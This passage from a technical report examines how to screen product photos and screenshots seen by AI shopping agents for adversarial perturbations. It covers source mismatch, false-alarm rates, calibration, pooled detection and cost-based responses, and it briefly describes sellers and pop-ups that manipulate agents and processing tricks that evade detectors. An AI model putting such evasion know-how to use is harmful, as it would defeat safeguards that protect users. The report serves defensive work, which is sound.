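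Abecidan and colleagues' work on the 243 processing combinations addresses that question more directly. They looked for a small set of combinations that could stand in for all 243. For images processed with any of the 243, a detector trained on some combination in the set had to do nearly as well as one trained on the same combination as the images. Keeping the loss within 10 points took five combinations, and keeping it within 2 points took 26. They then trained a neural network on mixtures of the most useful combinations and tested it on Flickr photographs whose processing they didn't know.

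Detectors trained on standard collections had error rates on Flickr images 16 to 20 percentage points higher than a detector trained on Flickr itself. The best of five chosen mixtures reduced that gap to 10 points with only 11,000 cover images for training, while the standard collections had 64,000 or more. Choosing the right variety evidently mattered more than having many images. However, the gap ranged from 10 to 18 points across the five mixtures, and nobody would have known in advance which was best. Even the detector trained on Flickr was wrong 24% of the time, so the best mixture still had an error of about 34%.

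A detector trained on Flickr photographs lost 7 to 13 points on the other collections, which suggests that images from the web are a fairly good starting point. Collecting suitable images is likely to be the hard part, because training a detector in SADBench took at most about half an hour on one powerful graphics card, and checking an image took about 1.5 milliseconds.

### Matching the source

The alternative to training on a mixture is to find or make training images that resemble the pictures being examined. *Effects and Solutions of Cover-Source Mismatch in Image Steganalysis* (Giboulot, Cogranne and colleagues, 2020) compared mixed training with a system that first identifies an image's source and then uses a detector trained for that source. With the older detectors of that period, mixed training needed many more examples to do equally well.

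Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, match a whole batch of images to a training set. They describe each image with about 8,000 numbers and find the main directions in which those numbers vary across the batch. They do the same for each candidate training set and measure the angles between the two sets of directions. The distance between the batch and a training set is the average squared sine of these angles, so it is 0 if the directions coincide and 1 if they are all at right angles. The training set with the smallest distance should produce the best detector for the batch.

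The method doesn't require knowing which images carry a message. It works about equally well if none, half or all of them do, which would be useful to a defender who doesn't know how many attacks are in a sample. Batch size matters much more. The table shows how often the chosen training set led to a loss of more than 5 points, across 1,000 kinds of processing.

| Images in the batch | Cases with a loss above 5 points |
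|---|---|
| 10 | 24–45% |
| 100 | 2.5–4.6% |
| 500 | 1.5–2.0% |

If none of the available training sets is close enough, the defender can redevelop raw photographs with different settings until the distance shrinks. Abecidan and colleagues tried this on 30,000 source-target pairs where the original loss was above 20 points. In 88% of them, the loss fell to 5 points or less within 100 attempts.

This remedy would suit a company whose agent often visits the same large shop. The company could collect thousands of product photos from that shop and match their processing, although sellers' photos would still have different histories before the upload. The top row of the table would apply to an agent that visits an unfamiliar shop with ten product photos. A classifier that picks a suitable detector for each image needs no batch, and in the same experiments it left losses above 5 points in 8.7%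 of cases. But it chose among eight sources selected to represent all the processing in the test, and a picture from the web may resemble none of them.

### Declining to decide

A detector could also recognise that an image is unfamiliar and give no verdict. The survey *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to detect mismatch and raise an alarm or prevent a decision. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) proposes a way to detect when a classifier is unreliable, but it also needs a set of images from one source.

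Levecque, Klein and colleagues take a narrower approach that lets the analyst set a very small false-positive rate in advance. They limit the method to JPEG images saved at the highest quality, because they can accurately describe the statistics of ordinary images of that kind. A screening system could use similar specialised tests where they apply and treat all other images as undecided, which might include most images on the web.

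An agent still has to do something with a picture that the detector can't classify. If it treats the picture as safe, a seller can escape screening by processing a photo in an unusual way before or after adding a perturbation. If it blocks the picture, honest sellers with unusual cameras or software lose customers. It could instead rely only on the product's text and price, which would often be enough to find the cheapest option but not to judge a colour or pattern.

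Sellers also choose their own source, and changes are harder to detect in images from some sources than from others. On the noisy Canon camera, light sharpening raised the error of Giboulot and colleagues' matched detector from 17% to 36%. With heavy sharpening, the network usually failed to learn any difference between cover and stego images. An attacker may therefore prefer a noisy, sharpened photo even when the defender has plenty of similar training images.

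### Screenshots

All of these tests used photographs or satellite images. A screenshot of a web page mixes photographs with text, icons, advertisements and computer-generated pictures, so a defender who examines it as one image has to deal with several sources. The test results apply more directly to the separate pictures on the page than to the whole screenshot.

The layout of a page can produce the same confusion as a noisy camera. Suppose photographs with noise of standard deviation 5 fill 40% of a page and the rest is plain, noiseless background. The average squared residual over the whole page is 10. An attack that moves every value in the photographs by 1 step raises this average to 10.4, the same as for an unaltered page with photographs filling 41.6% of it.

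Text is a bigger problem for a simple energy test. At the edge of a black letter on a white background, neighbouring pixels can differ by 255. The square of that difference is 65,025, as much energy as an attack adds by changing 65,025 values by 1 step each. SPAM, the compact steganalysis method, ignores differences larger than 3, so it avoids most of this effect. But the browser draws grey pixels to smooth the edges of letters, and those may produce small differences that are rare in photographs.

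Generated images have no sensor noise. Their fine texture comes from the generating model and any later processing, so a detector trained only on camera images might flag unaltered ones or miss attacks on them. The defender would have to test for both errors. Advertisements often place sharp lettering over a photograph, so a single image can combine regions with very different statistics.

The company that runs the agent has one advantage over a forensic investigator, because it can control the browser, the screen size and the screenshot software. It can record many ordinary pages with the same settings and use them for training and calibration. It may also be able to examine each picture file before the browser resizes it. These steps remove differences that arise on the agent's side, but not those from the seller's camera and editing software or the website's compression.

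## How many false alarms would screening produce?

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. VoteAlign, the detector by Wan and Yang, found 99.97% of attacks in its main test and wrongly flagged 0.027% of ordinary images. At those rates, if one image in a million is an attack, the detector would raise about 270 false alarms for every attack it found. If one in a thousand is an attack, about 79% of its alarms would be correct. How much false alarms burden a user also depends on how many images the agent checks during a task and what it does after an alarm.

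### The share of alarms that are correct

Let p be the share of images that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. By Bayes' rule,

share of alarms that are correct = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

With VoteAlign's rates, a million images would give these results:

| Share of images that are attacks | Attacks found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
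| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 270 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 270 | 3.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 270 | 27% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 270 | 79% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because nearly all the images in each row are ordinary. An alarm multiplies the odds that an image is an attack by d/f, the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, which is about 3,700 here. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate can multiply those odds by at most 20, so if one image in a thousand is an attack, at most 2% of its alarms are correct.

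These figures don't measure how many attacks the detector misses. If attackers who knew about VoteAlign cut its detection rate to 20%, four out of five attacks would get through, but at one attack per thousand images, 43% of its alarms would still be correct.

The argument comes from intrusion detection, where software searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives an example with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every record of an intrusion, a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would raise that share only to about 42%, so whether an alarm can be trusted depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection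 rate.

Axelsson also considers studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most would stop trusting a device long before half of its alarms were false. Burglars have long exploited this, because guards who are used to false alarms react less to a real one.

A defender rarely knows p in advance, and it varies between websites. It is probably much lower for a manufacturer's own photos than for photos on a marketplace where anyone can open an account. An alarm from the same detector is therefore stronger evidence of an attack when the photo comes from the marketplace.

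### From images to interrupted tasks

A user notices interrupted tasks rather than the false-alarm rate per image. If an agent checks n independent images, each with false-alarm rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a task with 50 screenshots in three situations. In the second, the screenshots show only ten different pages, five times each, and the detector always gives the same page the same score. In the third, the defender cuts each screenshot into 52 squares, tests each square, and treats all 2,600 tests as independent.

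| False-positive rate per test | 50 different screenshots | Ten pages seen five times each | 52 squares in each screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 40% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 39% | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 1.0% | 93% |
| 0.027% | 1.3% | 0.3% | 50% |

Repeated views of a page concentrate false alarms in fewer tasks without changing the average number. A task that includes a wrongly flagged page produces five alarms, unless the software saves its first result. Scrolling alters the screenshot slightly, so a real task probably falls between the first two columns. Because scores are consistent, one wrongly flagged photo of a popular product could also interrupt every agent that visits the page.

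Neighbouring squares resemble one another, so the last column overstates the problem. A defender who doesn't know how strongly the tests are related can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-positive rate by the number of tests. Levecque, Klein and colleagues use it in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* to combine 64 tests on one image. To keep the chance of a false alarm at or below 1% across a task with 2,600 tests, each test would need a false-positive rate of about one in 260,000. That requires a stricter threshold, so the detector finds fewer attacks. In the Gaussian model, a detector with a separation of 5 finds 97% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but only about 70% at one in 260,000.

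*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured how often false alarms would stop an agent's task when detectors screen text for planted instructions. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless tool outputs from AgentDojo, a collection of test tasks for agents, and would have stopped 69.1% of tasks. PIGuard flagged almost as many outputs, 29.5%, but would have stopped 59.8% of tasks. The difference in stopped tasks may be due to chance, or PIGuard's alarms may have been concentrated in fewer tasks.

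The rates also depended heavily on the kind of text. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 66.9% of the outputs in a second agent benchmark. A defender therefore has to measure false alarms on the material the agent receives. For image screening, that means product photos and screenshots after the site and browser have processed them.

### How many images it takes to establish a rate

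A detector with a false-positive rate of f has a (1 − f)ⁿ chance of raising no alarms on n ordinary images. If a detector raises none and that chance is below 5%, the defender can say with 95% confidence that its true rate is below f. This takes about 3/f images, so showing a rate below 0.01% takes about 30,000 images with no false alarms. One false alarm raises the number needed to about 47,000.

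Small tests can make a detector look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues studied attacks that used visible pop-ups against web agents, and ran each defence 60 times on harmless pages with each of two agents. None of the detectors raised an alarm, while a defence called DeAction raised one in 43 of 60 runs with one agent and 5 of 60 with the other. No alarms in 60 independent runs is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 5%, which would interrupt most tasks with 50 checks. The 60 runs covered only 20 pages, so the evidence is weaker if repeated runs on the same page tend to agree. If they always agreed, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

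Very low false-alarm rates are impractical to measure by counting false alarms. Levecque and colleagues estimate that reliably checking a rate of one in a billion would take more than 10 billion images, so they instead calculate the rate from the rounding errors that appear when software opens a JPEG saved at the highest quality. The calculation worked on synthetic images with independent pixels, but on real photographs the detector raised more false alarms than the theory allowed. They corrected this by discarding smooth blocks, where rounding errors are related, and by comparing each photo with real untouched ones instead of a formula. The corrected method left 3% of images unclassified. At low false-alarm rates, it also found far fewer hidden messages than an existing method whose false-alarm rate is harder to control.

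A defender could instead fit a bell curve to the scores and extrapolate to false-positive rates too low to measure, but this would produce many more false alarms than planned if the scores had much heavier tails than the curve. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006), Ker reports such tails in the errors of steganalysis methods, which often resembled a t-distribution with about two degrees of freedom. Under a bell curve, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% requires raising the threshold by about a third, from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. Under that t-distribution, the threshold has to more than triple.

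### A threshold with a safety margin

Setting the threshold at the score that 0.1% of calibration images exceed is an obvious method, but it can produce a false-positive rate above 0.1%. If the sample happens to contain few high-scoring images, the threshold will be too low. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with a target of 5%, and the true rate met the target only about half the time.

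Their remedy, Neyman–Pearson calibration, adds a safety margin. The defender chooses a target rate α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable chance of missing the target. After sorting the scores of n ordinary images from lowest to highest, the defender sets the threshold at the kth score, where k is the smallest rank for which

Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ, summing over j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images from n. The sum is the probability that at least k of the n images score below the level that a share of exactly α of all ordinary images exceed. If that happens, the threshold is too low, so the rule keeps this probability at or below δ. The rule works whatever the shape of the scores' distribution.

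The safest choice is the highest score in the sample, which is still too low with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The method therefore needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) images. For a target of 0.1% and a tolerance of 5%, that is 2,995. More images allow a less extreme threshold:

| Calibration images | Scores above the threshold, simple method | Scores above the threshold, Neyman–Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 0 |
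| 10,000 | 10 | 4 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 38 |

With few calibration images, the safety margin causes more missed attacks, and the threshold depends heavily on which images are in the sample. When Wan and Yang recalibrated VoteAlign on different samples of 3,000 images, its measured false-positive rate ranged from 0.007% to 0.036%. With samples of 20,000, it ranged from 0.024% to 0.031%. Their guarantee covers the whole detector even though they calibrated only its first stage, because the second stage can only cancel alarms.

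*PVDetector* (2026), which looks for prompt injection in text, aims for a false-positive rate of at most 1% but calibrates on only 100 harmless requests. The Neyman–Pearson rule requires at least 299 for that target at the same 5% tolerance. Even with the threshold set at the highest of the 100 scores, the true false-positive rate would exceed 1% in about 37% of such calibrations.

The guarantee also requires the calibration images and future images to be drawn independently from the same distribution. Three thousand photos from one seller are not 3,000 independent examples of what sellers upload. A change of image source can also make the measured rate meaningless. The defender should sample the full range of sellers and pages the agent will encounter, and repeat the calibration when a site changes how it processes images.

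A retrained detector also needs a new calibration. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD-2B on their pop-up attacks, the attackers' success rate fell from about 90% to zero on both agents. But the detector's false alarm rate on similar pop-ups with harmless notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one agent and 76.7% on the other. It had apparently learned to recognise the pop-ups rather than the malicious content. A detector retrained on adversarial perturbations could make a similar mistake, such as flagging every sharpened photo.

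Once a detector is deployed, the defender can monitor its overall alarm rate. If attacks are very rare, nearly every alarm is false, so the alarm rate is a good estimate of the false-positive rate. A sudden rise could come from a new kind of ordinary image or a wave of attacks, and someone would have to examine a sample of the flagged images to find out which.

*Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* describes another warning sign, contradictions between two classifiers. The method adds a new hidden message to every test image, then uses a second classifier to distinguish images with one message from images with two. If the first classifier classifies an image as clean, the second should find one message in the altered copy. Contradictions were much more common when the test images came from an unfamiliar source. The check cannot catch an image that both classifiers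 misclassify consistently.

### Many photos from one seller

A defender can combine weak evidence from single images into strong evidence, an approach called pooled steganalysis. Ker studied a warden who scores each of N images and wants to know whether any carries a hidden message. If every image is altered and each score rises by s standard deviations, the average score rises by s√N of its own standard deviations. If only m images are altered, the average rises by sm/√N of its standard deviations.

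The best way to combine the scores therefore depends on what the attacker does. The table compares two methods for a seller with 100 photos, assuming independent Gaussian scores and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest seller.

| Method | All 100 photos altered, each score up by 1 | One photo altered, its score up by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | nearly 100% | 2% |
| Highest score | 28% | 24% |

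Averaging catches the first seller almost every time, though testing just one of those photos at a 1% false positive rate would catch only 9% of attacks. For the second seller, averaging weakens the evidence by combining the altered photo with 99 untouched ones. Testing the altered photo alone would catch 75% of attacks, but the defender doesn't know which photo to test.

Ker's steganographer faces the same choice between spreading a message thinly and filling a few images. Concentrating the message is best if the warden only counts the positive scores, but the choice makes no difference if the warden averages the scores. If the warden uses a likelihood-ratio test, the steganographer should spread a very small payload over all the images but concentrate a larger one. Ker's experiments on sets of up to 4,000 photographs broadly agreed with the theory, although the sets were too small to test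 the prediction for very small payloads.

A dishonest seller has less reason to spread the attack across several photos, because one altered photo can be enough to win the click. The seller could also open a new account with a single product, leaving nothing to pool. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* similarly warns that pooling may fail in practice against hidden messages, because a single image can carry so much. Collecting reports from many agents that saw the same photo does not help either, since repeated reports add no information if the detector always gives the same file the same score.

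Pooling can also increase false alarms. Suppose an honest seller's camera raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations, too little to notice in one photo. Averaging reduces the random variation but not this bias. With a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms, the chance of wrongly flagging the seller rises to about 9% with 100 photos and 80% with 1,000. Ker found that a small bias in some kinds of image caused the pooled detectors to produce a very large number of false positives in this way.

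One of Ker's remedies is to estimate the bias from the images themselves and look for a group that differs from the rest. This could expose a few altered photos among many untouched ones, but not a seller who altered every photo equally. In *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis*, Kaziakhmedov and Fridrich (2025) train a neural network to combine the scores. The network is more accurate than earlier methods on sets of varying size and payload. For agents, such methods are most promising against large sellers who alter many listings.

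### The threshold with the lowest expected cost

The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let q be the probability that an image is an attack, given its score. Responding to an alarm costs a if the image is ordinary. If it is an attack, the response prevents a share e of the harm H. Responding pays if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its expected cost:

q × e × H > (1 − q) × a

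By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals the likelihood ratio L of the score multiplied by p/(1 − p), the odds of an attack before seeing the score. The defender should therefore respond when

L > (1 − p)/p × a/(eH)

Suppose a false alarm costs 10 cents of the user's time, a successful attack costs $50, and the response always stops the attack. For a detector with Gaussian scores and a separation of 5, the best thresholds are:

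| Share of images that are attacks | Likelihood ratio needed | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 0.42% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 0.10% | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.003% | 84% |

As attacks become rarer, the defender should require stronger evidence before flagging an image and accept more missed attacks. With one attack per million images, a much weaker detector, with a separation of 1.36, would flag practically nothing at its best threshold, so running it would bring almost no benefit.

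Screening can save money even when most alarms are false. At one attack per million images, VoteAlign's 270 false alarms would cost $27 at these prices, and the attack it stopped would have cost $50. But if users approved more than about 46% of real attacks without looking at the alarms, the alarms would cost more than they saved.

### Choosing a response

A defender can respond to different alarms in different ways. The table shows when each response is cheapest, using invented costs and again assuming that a successful attack does $50 of harm.

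| Response | Cost on an ordinary image | Share of harm prevented | Cheapest when the probability of an attack is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | Below 0.01% |
| Re-encode the picture | $0.001 | 20% | 0.01% to 0.03% |
| Run a slower check | $0.01 | 90% | 0.03% to 3.5% |
| Ask the user | $0.10 | 95% | 3.5% to 26% |
| Block the picture | $1 | 100% | Above 26% |

Re-encoding is cheap enough to use on very weak evidence, but many attacks survive it. Blocking makes honest sellers lose customers, so it makes sense only when an attack is fairly likely or would have severe consequences. With $5,000 at stake instead of $50, blocking would be the cheapest response once the probability of an attack exceeded about 0.4%.

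A slower second check, as in VALD, lets the first stage use a loose threshold. If the first stage flags 5% of ordinary pictures and the second wrongly confirms one in 100 of those, the overall false-positive rate is 0.05%. The second stage's rate has to be measured on pictures that the first stage has already flagged. Both stages may wrongly flag a heavily sharpened photo, so multiplying the false-positive rates of two separately tested detectors can greatly underestimate the overall rate.

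Asking a person works only if they can answer the question. Users cannot see a small perturbation, so asking them whether a photo looks suspicious is of little use. The agent could instead tell them that it is about to buy a $90 item although a similar one costs $60. They can judge that purchase without knowing anything about pixels.

The agent can also delay its response to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. A shopping agent could keep browsing after an alarm and act on it only if it is about to buy the product in the flagged picture. With a 5% false-positive rate and 50 screenshots per task, stopping for any alarm would interrupt 92% of tasks, while waiting would interrupt about 5% of tasks that end in one purchase. The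 agent would also have to settle outstanding alarms before other potentially harmful actions, such as running a program or sending a private file, because the picture could trigger them before the purchase.
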